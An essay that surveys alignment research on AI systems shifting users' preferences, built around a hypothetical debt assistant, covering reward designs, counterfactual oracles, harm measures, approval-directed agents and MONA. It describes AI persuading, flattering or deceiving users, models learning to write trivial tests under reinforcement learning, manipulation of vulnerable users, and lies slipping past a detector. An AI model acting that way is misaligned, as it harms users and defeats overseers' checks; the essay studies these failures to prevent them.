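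Averaging also makes sense only if a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. Natural Bob could protect himself by changing his −100 to −10,000, but conspiracist Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Another problem with real-time reward is that the AI's actions determine whose scores count. In one of the paper's examples, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet under real-time reward, doing nothing for three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An average with fixed weights would always preserve a preference that all selves share, but real-time reward does not do so here. An assistant under this objective could increase its reward by turning Ana into someone who gives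 everything high ratings.

To avoid comparing scores between selves, Carroll and colleagues propose letting every self veto a policy. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. They call the complete rule ParetoUD.

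The rule does permit some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

Under the rule, the AI takes no action for Bob, Diana, Derek or Ana. Natural Bob vetoes any policy that includes showing conspiracy material, because each showing leaves him 110 points worse off than doing nothing. Monday's Ana vetoes soothing and persuading, and the persuaded Ana vetoes solving, because she rates it 5 and doing nothing 6.

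The persuaded Ana has this veto even if the assistant never persuades anyone, because Θ includes every cognitive state that some policy could produce. An assistant that is *able* to talk Ana out of minding her debts is therefore forbidden to help her pay them. A more persuasive assistant could produce more such states, and each one might rule out further actions but could not permit new ones. Inaction is also bad for Ana, because her debts keep growing.

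If the designers removed the persuaded Ana from Θ, solving would pass. But to justify removing her, they would have to say that persuasion was the wrong way to change Ana, a judgment the rule was meant to make unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are hard to avoid. They add that if no helpful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system.

### Constraints on how far an AI may change someone

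In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should try to govern this influence. They propose an AI that maximizes its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, using only policies that satisfy five constraints.

The constraint called *reflective endorsement* requires that

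D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

Here τ is the whole course of events, including how the person changed, and θ_T is her preference state at the end. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, for instance because she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The designers choose ε_refl, the most dissatisfaction they will tolerate. This constraint could rule out soothing, which Ana rates only 3 after a year. But Ana is content after being persuaded, so persuasion easily satisfies it. Used alone, the constraint has the same weakness as final reward, so the other four constraints would have to stop the assistant from persuading her.

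The *epistemic integrity* constraint forbids the AI from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape what the person wants. The assistant couldn't tell Ana that her creditors will probably give up. It could still tell her that money isn't worth worrying about, because Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to factual errors, not moral disagreements.

Under *inner coherence*, the AI has to limit conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from momentary wants and practical goals up to identity and values. Suppose Ana is troubled partly because she thinks of herself as someone who pays what she owes. Paying the debts would end this conflict, but so would giving up that idea of herself, and the assistant could probably bring that about sooner. Elster's fox also ended a conflict by giving up a desire. So this constraint might even favor persuading Ana to change how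 she sees herself.

*Bounded influence* is the most promising of the five. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. The constraint limits Δ at every moment and also limits its total over time. Suppose θ records how much Ana minds her debts on a scale from 0 to 10, the baseline would leave her at 8, and the limit on Δ is 1. The assistant then can't bring her below 7 on average, however slowly it works.

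This limits the size of a change, whether or not the change is good. If θ also recorded Ana's dread of envelopes, the same limit would stop the assistant from reducing that dread from 8 to 3. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss large changes that cancel out. A policy equally likely to make Ana mind her debts 2 points more or 2 points less would count as no influence.

The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires the AI to keep the person's options open when it isn't sure what she wants. This would favor dealing with the debts, since a court judgment would leave Ana with fewer choices. But Kanwal and Tran give no formula for the constraint. It also constrains the AI less when the AI is confident about the person's preferences, as the assistant may be once it has persuaded Ana.

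Together, these constraints would make persuasion harder than it is under final reward. Most of the protection comes from bounded influence, which depends on the baseline and limits that designers choose. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch, leave these choices open and report no experiments. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. Designers still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

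### What would make a change legitimate

Bob's and Diana's numbers are identical, so the difference between them must lie in something the numbers don't measure, most plausibly how each of them came to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, an AI should take account of legitimate changes and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones. Someone may give different answers later because she has worked out what she thinks, or because her answers vary at random. The appropriate statistical method depends on which it is, so designers have to understand what caused the change.

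*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as possible causes of preference change. It also points out that switching to informed preferences doesn't settle which preferences should count, because a person's informed preferences can change too.

People often have views about which of their preferences they would like to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these preference-change preferences and distinguish permissible changes from outright manipulation. Designers could ask about these preferences before the assistant has any influence. On Monday, they could ask Ana whether she would like to be less afraid of opening envelopes and whether she would like to care less about what she owes. She might well say yes to the first and no to the second. The Dynamic Reward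 MDP cannot directly represent these answers, because its reward functions score the AI's actions and their results in the world, but not changes from one reward function to another.

Pettigrew has suggested a related test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. He asks that people approve of a nudge both before and after it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterward. As Carroll and colleagues explain, Pettigrew objects that a manipulator could pass their test by changing what people value.

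This double test works well for Ana. She would approve of losing her dread of envelopes both before and after the change, but on Monday she would refuse to let the assistant talk her out of minding the debts. The test is too strict for some other people. A man who has grown up despising his neighbors might refuse in advance any conversation that could change his mind, yet be right to value the change afterward. An AI could also get around the test with a series of small changes, each of which the person accepts before and after, though she would have refused the whole series at the start.

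Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, has made legitimate value change a subject in its own right. She proposes judging a change more by the process that produced it than by whether the person approves of it at any particular time. Roughly, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person remains able to notice how their values are changing and to correct them. A process is suspect if it cuts the person off from other views or makes it hard for them to change their mind again.

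On this account, the assistant may help Ana open one letter a week if she can easily stop. It must not repeat the same reassurance every evening while steering her away from the letters and from anyone who might disagree. But suppose it gives her honest arguments that she worries too much about money, and she discusses them with her sister, reads the letters and still changes her mind. That change could be legitimate, and if so, her rating of 9 should count. This seems right, because otherwise the designers would be forbidding Ana to learn anything from the assistant about what matters.

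This account gives the reward a better target, but it is hard to implement. An estimator would have to judge from the record whether Ana could have changed course, and the assistant produces much of that record. It could ask her every evening whether she wants to look at the letters, in a tone that makes it easy to say no, and the transcript would appear to show that she chose freely 300 times. Ana's preferences would also have changed somewhat over a year without the assistant, so the designers can't tell how much of the change it caused unless they can estimate what she would have come to want on her own.

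## Judging by what would have happened without the AI

Designers could use an estimate of what Ana would have come to want on her own in the reward in two ways, both called "counterfactual". They could change the judge, so that Ana as she would have been without the assistant rates the actual Ana's year. Or they could keep the actual Ana's rating and subtract a baseline, such as the rating she would have given if the assistant had done nothing. Only changing the judge removes the reward for persuading her.

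### An Ana who never met the assistant

Carroll and colleagues give a formula for such a judge in their Dynamic Reward MDP, the model in which an AI can change how a person scores its actions. Under their *natural shifts reward*, an interaction is worth

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1).

Each event that really happened gets the score the person would have given it at that point if the AI had done nothing from the start. The formula averages over the different ways she might have developed. If Ana would have minded her debts a little less by December anyway, that slightly calmer Ana judges December. The Ana whom the AI persuaded doesn't judge any step, so if the judge also knows the facts, solving earns 8 and persuading earns 2.

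This is more flexible than holding Monday's preferences fixed. An AI rewarded by conspiracist Bob's starting preferences would keep him a conspiracy theorist. With natural shifts, the AI shows him one more conspiracy theory because he wants it at that moment. It then stops, because without the AI he would have returned to his natural state by the next step. Over three steps it earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

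The natural shifts objective removes the path from the AI's actions, through the person's changed preferences, to the reward. The AI can still change the person while pursuing outcomes they would have liked without its influence. Derek would still want to be a poet if left alone, so the AI still talks him into a career he will hate. A reader who has never been fed clickbait rates it highly, so the AI keeps serving it after the real reader has stopped trusting the recommendations. The objective also doesn't aim to help people improve beyond how they would have developed alone, because it judges outcomes by preferences that exclude all of the AI's influence, good and bad.

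Carroll and colleagues' *constrained real-time reward* forbids the influence itself. It adds up the scores that the actual person gives at each step, but considers only policies for which

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

where ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. This protects Derek, but at a high price. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence leaves some room for change, while this rule leaves none. Cognitive states include beliefs, so even telling Ana what she owes would break it. In most of the paper's examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing.

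### Ignoring some effects and rewarding the rest

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let designers choose which of the AI's effects to leave out. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The AI picks the action *a* that maximizes

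U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been under a default action ā, and everything else responds to what the AI actually does. In the causal diagram, this removes the arrows that run into the delicate part from the AI's actions and from the rest of the world.

In their example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because most of the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get the 10. If the person's position counts as delicate, the robot calculates as though the person will still be there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

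That last feature only partly protects Ana. The calculation restarts from the present state at every decision, so if ordinary reassurance happened to make her mind her debts less, tomorrow's default would start from her changed attitude. The assistant would have no incentive to push her further, but it could take advantage of the change that had already happened. Natural shifts doesn't have this problem, because its default starts before the first conversation.

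The designers must also decide what to treat as delicate. Suppose Ana's dread of envelopes is at 8, and she will open letters by herself only when it falls below 5. A month of gentle practice would lower it to 3. If her dread is delicate, the calculation holds it at 8, so the letters stay shut and the AI gets no reward for the practice. It would still get the full reward for writing to the creditors for her. If her dread isn't delicate, the AI is rewarded for the practice, but also for falsely telling her that the letters are harmless.

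Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. The method slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Even a random recommender caused some drift in preferences. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Nobody has shown that a person's attitude to money is stable in this sense over 300 evenings of conversation.

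### Penalizing the change instead

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) kept the actual user as a judge and added two others. One is the user as he was at the start. The other is the user as he would have become with a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender. The reward is a weighted sum,

r(u_t) + ν₁ · r(u_0) + ν₂ · r(u_t^random),

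where each r scores the same recommended item by a different set of preferences. If the recommender makes someone love an item that neither of the other judges would want, it loses most of what it gained.

They tested this on simulated users, in a setting designed so that a recommender would do better by shifting users' preferences. The results below are for recommenders trained to look several steps ahead, with the three judges weighted equally.

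| Who scores the recommended items | Trained on the actual user's score alone | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| The user as he has become | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user as he was at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 2 points and kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. In Ana's case, with Monday's Ana and an uninfluenced Ana as the extra judges, solving would score 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 and persuading would score 9 + 2 + 2 = 13. Unlike a cut path, a penalty can be outweighed, since persuading would still get the higher total if the persuaded Ana's scores were extreme enough. The penalty also treats every unfamiliar change as suspect, including good ones. It is unclear what should correspond to the random feed in Ana's case, because a chatbot that gave random replies would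 not be much like having no chatbot.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong found a way to get real evidence about a world the AI hasn't influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can cheat by making its predictions come true. To prevent this, they have a random event occasionally hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. In all other cases, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

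R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², under which the best answer is the honest average forecast. Only hidden answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

They demonstrated this with 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. When a forecast is published, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would forecast 10.5, the only forecast that matches the profit it produces, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6, which is the profit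 if nobody reads the forecast, even though publishing it would make it wrong.

This prevents the answer from affecting the reward by influencing the people who read it, so it suits the problem of predicting how someone would judge without the AI's influence. The designers could ask an oracle how Ana would rate the four options in three months if the assistant stayed silent. Occasionally they would hide the answer, silence the assistant for three months, and then ask Ana for her ratings.

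The oracle gets no reward for being useful, and it can answer only questions that someone can check in the hidden cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Ana could create the same problem by using another company's chatbot during her three months.

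*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two linked copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the answer is hidden only inside the model that the AI plans with. Ana then avoids her three months of silence, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the model.

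### Subtracting a baseline changes nothing by itself

The other counterfactual design keeps the actual Ana's rating and rewards the assistant for the improvement over a baseline. This sounds fairer, because the assistant no longer gets credit for a year that would have gone well anyway. But let W(a) be Ana's rating after action a, and let B be a baseline that the action cannot affect. For any two actions a and a′,

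[W(a) − B] − [W(a′) − B] = W(a) − W(a′).

Subtracting the baseline B from the rating of every action doesn't change how the actions compare. This also holds for averages, even if B differs from person to person or from day to day. Ana rates her year 4 if the AI does nothing, so subtracting 4 turns her ratings of 4, 7, 3 and 9 into 0, 3, −1 and 5.

| What the assistant does | Ana's own rating after a year | Minus 4 | Informed, uninfluenced Ana's rating | Minus 4 |
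|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Solve | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Soothe | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Persuade | 9 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

Persuading still beats solving by 2 points. Engineers often subtract baselines to make training less noisy, but that doesn't change which behavior is best. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) note that, in medicine too, choosing the treatment with the best recovery rate is the same as choosing the one that most improves on no treatment. Farquhar and colleagues' objective also measures the difference from a default action, but the term they subtract is a constant. The default still matters there because it also fixes the delicate state.

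A baseline does matter if the designers use it as a limit. The rule "never leave Ana worse off than if you had done nothing" forbids soothing, which scores −1. It forbids persuading only if the informed, uninfluenced Ana supplies the ratings, because the persuaded Ana says she is 5 points better off. The effect of a threshold, such as acting only when the expected gain is at least 2 points, also depends on which Ana supplies the ratings.

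A baseline does harm if the AI can shift it. Suppose each evening's reward is how much calmer Ana is at the end of the conversation than at the start. Soothing her raises her calm from 2 to 8 but wears off by the next day, so it earns 6 points every evening and 180 in a month. Solving her problem might raise her calm from 2 to 8 for good, but would earn 6 points only once. EmoLLM's reward for improvement avoids this within a single dialogue because the model can't change how the user felt at the start, but an assistant that returns every evening can affect how she feels at the start of the next conversation. Asking Ana how her year would have gone without the assistant is no safer, because the assistant could exaggerate what it had saved her from.

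### Counting harm separately from benefit

Richens and colleagues use a baseline in a way that does change the ranking, by giving losses more weight than gains. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The harm done by action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

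Here ā is a default action, y* is an outcome it might have led to, and U is the person's utility. Given what actually happened, the formula compares the person's utility with what it would have been under the default, and counts the difference only where the default would have been better. Benefit is defined the same way with the subtraction reversed, and the average gain over the default equals average benefit minus average harm.

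Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover.

| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 |
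| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

Someone who looks only at recovery has no reason to prefer either treatment, but most doctors would choose treatment 1. Richens and colleagues capture that preference by maximizing U − λh, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. Treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has money in the stock market, and her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximizes her average return multiplies the stake by 20. A risk-averse assistant never makes the $10 trade, and may cancel her investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the $10 trade.

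They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective computed only from actions, circumstances and outcomes will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even with retraining. So Ana's designers couldn't rely on marking down harmful replies in the training data.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a similar definition of harm to set a limit on it. It counts harm only where a human expert would have made the right prediction without the system's help, and looks for settings that keep the average harm below a level the user chooses.

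None of this helps Ana if U comes from her after she has been persuaded. She then rates the persuasion as harmless, so the penalty is zero however large λ is.

### Compared with what?

Defining harm by comparison with a default has two old problems, one of which is omission. If a woman decides not to give her friend a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them, but she hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here is not giving. If she were a shop clerk and he had already paid, the default would be handing over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him.

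The default therefore depends on what people owe each other, which no causal model contains. If the default for Ana's assistant is silence, then silence never harms her. If the default is competent help with the debts, which Ana would rate 8 if she were informed and uninfluenced, then silence harms her by 4 points and soothing harms her by 5. A company that sells an AI companion and one that sells an AI debt adviser could reasonably choose different defaults for the same conversation.

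The other problem is pre-emption. A thief steals a man's golf clubs a moment before a second thief would have taken them. The man would have lost the clubs either way, yet the first thief clearly harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this by ignoring the path through the second thief, much as Farquhar and colleagues ignore paths through delicate states. They imagine that the first thief had not stolen the clubs but the second thief still did nothing, as he actually did, so the man would have kept them.

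Pre-emption is a practical worry in Ana's case. If, without her assistant, she would have talked to another company's chatbot that also persuaded her not to mind the debts, then the ordinary comparison implies that her assistant made no difference. Either company could claim this by pointing to the other's chatbot. The "uninfluenced" Ana would also have been persuaded, so she would give persuasion a 9. To avoid this, the designers would have to imagine a world without any such chatbot.

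Ignoring paths isn't always right. Suppose someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. If we ignore what the torturer would have done, the shooter just killed a man. Richens and colleagues think we should count every path here, although the case has the same causal structure as one in which a petty thief prevents a bigger theft. They conclude that "did she harm him?" has no single answer until someone specifies the comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, defines harm using a default level of utility instead of the default action that Richens and colleagues use. Under that definition, the designers would have to decide how good a year Ana is entitled to.

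### What a comparison group can show

Ana spends the year either with the assistant or without it. No one can observe both outcomes, so an estimate of how she would have fared otherwise can't be checked. A randomized trial avoids this problem for groups. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the people without it show how the others would have fared without it, on average.

However, averages don't show how many individuals a treatment harms. A trial of either treatment in Richens and colleagues' example would find that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recovered. From those numbers alone, the share of patients who would live without the treatment but die with it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about how the treatment works. Similarly, experiments alone can't identify Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific effects beyond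 a single time step.

Even so, Ana's designers could learn a lot from a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people with debts are split at random, so that 500 use the assistant for a year and 500 don't. The users rate their year 7.5 on average and the others 4, which looks like a great success, but the users also now mind their debts less. On a scale from 0 to 10, they mind them at 5, compared with 8 for the others. Because the groups were random, the assistant probably caused most of that drop from 8 to 5.

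People in the comparison group, who never had the assistant, can also serve as judges it hasn't influenced. The designers could write plain accounts of the users' years, including what each person owed and did, and ask these judges to rate them. If the judges give those years an average of 3 and years without the assistant an average of 4, the assistant has made people more satisfied with slightly worse lives. The judges are real people, so the designers don't have to simulate anyone. But the judges aren't Ana, and they may undervalue changes that the users were right to welcome.

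A trial can also miss harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who were vulnerable. If each of those users' ratings fell by 5 points, the average rating would fall by 0.1. In a trial of this size, if ratings typically vary by about 2 points, chance alone shifts the difference between the groups by about 0.13.

To reward the assistant for what it does with Ana in particular, the designers need an estimator that uses the comparison group to predict her uninfluenced verdict. It might look for people without the assistant who resemble her. If it judges resemblance partly by what she says in conversation, the assistant can get her to remark that she has never worried much about money. The estimator then matches her with people who are relaxed about debt and rate persuasion highly. Farquhar and colleagues' general rule is that the estimated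 default must not depend on anything the AI's action affects. Otherwise, the AI again has an incentive to control the delicate state.

Using only what the designers knew about Ana before her first conversation would close that route, but the estimator could still be wrong, and training would still push the assistant to exploit its mistakes. Carroll and colleagues' recommender experiment gives a small example of such an error. When they trained a recommender without the penalty on a learned model of the users, the model estimated that users with a random feed would score that recommender's choices at 1.48, but the true figure was −1.83. For the recommender trained with the penalty, the estimate was almost exact (4.41 against 4.43), and the model still ranked the two recommenders correctly. But their recommender could choose among only six kinds of feed, while Ana's assistant can say almost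 anything.

Evidence from before the first conversation also goes out of date. If Ana loses her job in August, she would have lost it without the assistant too, and might well have judged the rest of the year differently as a result. The estimator should take the job loss into account but ignore what the assistant said to her about it. It could confirm the job loss from payroll records, which the assistant didn't influence. If the only record is the conversation in which she told the assistant, the estimator has to work out how much of what she said describes the event and how much reflects the assistant's influence.

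## Limiting how the AI may pursue the reward

Under every anchor so far, Ana's assistant can raise its training reward without helping her. Designers could accept an imperfect reward and restrict how the assistant may raise it. For example, they could judge each act before anyone knows its result, forbid lies, keep the assistant close to a policy they trust, or reward it for preserving Ana's options. The test for each proposal, as for the anchors, is whether the assistant can still gain by changing the judge, distorting the evidence or exploiting the estimator's errors.

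### Approving acts instead of outcomes

Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, from the 2010s, describes an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each decision, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate every available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

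An assistant trying to win Ana's approval next year can plan to persuade her first. An approval-directed assistant instead judges that plan by what Ana would think of it now, and she would reject it.

Christiano prefers a verdict reached after a few hours of thought to one reached after centuries, because a few hours are unlikely to change a person's values and the verdict is easier to predict. He also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but it won't fight to protect a mistaken goal.

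How Hugh rates actions still matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses, or by rating risky behavior badly in general.

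Arthur is less useful because it acts only on ideas that also look good to Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it knew better ones. Christiano would give Hugh more time, computers and assistants, but an approver who doesn't understand debt law could still reject Ana's best option.

Arthur can also act on Hugh's mistakes, because an action that Hugh overrates without understanding it may get the highest score. Christiano suggests making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur wouldn't search for Hugh's errors, since Hugh wouldn't approve of that search. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about this answer, including that nobody has specified the mathematics that would replace picking the highest score. The answer is weaker still for an assistant trained on approval ratings, because training can find and reinforce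 overrated replies even if the assistant never looks for them.

*MONA* tests a related training method. At each step, the agent maximizes

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards of later steps. Here the agent's foresight comes from the overseer, who must judge the action without seeing what it leads to.

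Suppose an approver scores honest help tonight at 6 and a remark that money isn't worth worrying about at 3. The remark would make Ana easier to please, raising tomorrow's best reward from 5 to 9. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both evenings, so it would train the assistant to make the remark, which totals 12 against 11 for honest help. MONA uses only tonight's scores, so it would train the assistant to help honestly. This matters for an assistant that could otherwise gain from months of small nudges.

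In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Training with MONA prevented this. The resulting model earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. However, the multi-step cheating could return when the approval depended on observed outcomes.

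MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. Its own example is a chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief, and a soothing reply that the approver overrates in the moment would also be rewarded. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the approver. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize, so its developers advised in January 2025 against using it to train then-current systems.

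### An observer there is no reason to manipulate

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that Christiano's algorithms for building approval-directed agents would work well, but he thinks people may already show how the idea could work. Byrnes imagines a man called Alex who admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he finds the plan unattractive.

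Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that works alongside Sympathy Reward. It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and he believes it extends to imagined observers, even cartoon characters. Nobody can drug or deceive a cartoon character, so wanting to be worthy of one gives a person no reason to manipulate anyone.

This protects the real judge from the first route. But the imagined observer is a model in the AI's mind, and Byrnes asks what happens when that model differs from the person it represents. The real person couldn't make the judgments instead, because the AI might need billions or trillions of them. He also asks how a stand-in for an ordinary human could evaluate plans that no human understands. He has no answer to either question yet.

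A commenter on the post also objects that nothing corrects an imagined observer whose approval drifts away from what is good. The assistant's designers could correct its imagined Ana by checking it against the real one. But if the real Ana's answers determine what the imagined Ana approves of, the assistant may again gain by influencing the real Ana.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes gives a pessimistic argument that some people write themselves into fan fiction in which their hero compliments them. He then counters, more optimistically, that this is very uncommon. Even if it is uncommon in people, a training process that rewards an AI for its imagined observer's approval could easily favor imagining a lenient observer.

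### Why not install the idealized goal directly?

Designers could try to skip the observer and make the AI want "what an idealized version of us would want". Byrnes doesn't know how anyone would do this. He has in mind a hypothetical future AI that learns much as a brain does. Its programmers write a reward function, and its motives develop from experience with that reward. Byrnes has ideas for installing goals that are simple or concrete, that the programmers can check immediately, or that concern people's feelings, but what an idealized person would want is abstract, and nobody can check it at the time.

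So the designers might settle for a goal they can install, but Byrnes thinks the obvious ones fail. An AI that wants immediate human approval flatters people, while one that wants eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. Even an AI that takes pride in being helpful may flatter, because most people don't think it is kind or helpful to keep pressing a disagreement. In Ana's case, flattery resembles soothing and brainwashing resembles persuading.

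Byrnes would prefer an AI that, like a disagreeable nerd, takes pride in working out what is true and telling people. He hopes this pride could grow out of a dislike of being confused instead of a wish to impress anyone. Otherwise, he expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it seems. He calls this his favorite plan but also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

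### Whether a good motive would last

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) worries that an AI may not keep the right motive even if its designers manage to give it one. Suppose some process labels actions as good or bad, and the AI develops gut reactions from those labels. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually reach situations where they no longer match what the designers meant. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that earns positive feedback by kidnapping the families of the people who give the feedback. But if the AI stops learning from the labels, its reactions can become outdated as the world changes and its understanding grows.

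For example, Ana's assistant might learn in March to dislike hiding her creditors' letters. If the creditors switch to app notifications in September, that dislike may not stop it from muting the notifications. If it is still learning from Ana's approval, it may discover that she is happier when it mutes them.

Byrnes sees a similar dilemma in whether to lock in an AI's values. An AI with locked-in values can't take part in moral progress and may behave strangely when circumstances change a lot. If its values aren't locked in, nobody can predict what it will want. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but leans toward letting the AI keep learning and developing its values, as people do, and hopes it would use foresight to protect the values it cares about. When he is pessimistic, he fears that an AI that wants people to feel good, but also respects their norms, would gradually change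 those norms.

*Perils* suggests a partial answer, which is to let the AI learn only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks people learn what compassion is from others who are physically present, and don't unlearn it when they are alone. The designers of Ana's assistant could similarly update its idea of what she approves of using only answers it had no chance to influence. That would reduce the damage from a changed judge, but such answers would be scarce and go out of date.

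### Honesty as a constraint

A ban on lying doesn't require a theory of what is good for Ana. Kazeev and Phan propose such a ban because grading an AI on results rewards beneficial lies. They describe flattery and well-meant deception as mirror images, since flattery deceives people to win approval and well-meant deception does so to get good results.

A constraint is stricter than a penalty. Suppose the false warning about a lawsuit, which would get Ana to open her letters, is worth 9 to her, and the best honest reply is worth 7. If the designers subtract a penalty for lying, the lie still scores higher if the penalty is less than 2. A constraint rules out the lie, however much good it would do. If no acceptable reply would help, the AI can refuse.

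In training, though, something has to decide which replies are lies. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and gives them a reward of 0. The average lie then earns 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, far less than 7. But if the other 5% share a wording that always gets past the detector, a lie in that wording earns 9 every time. Training would favor such lies, so the constraint still depends on an estimator the AI can exploit.

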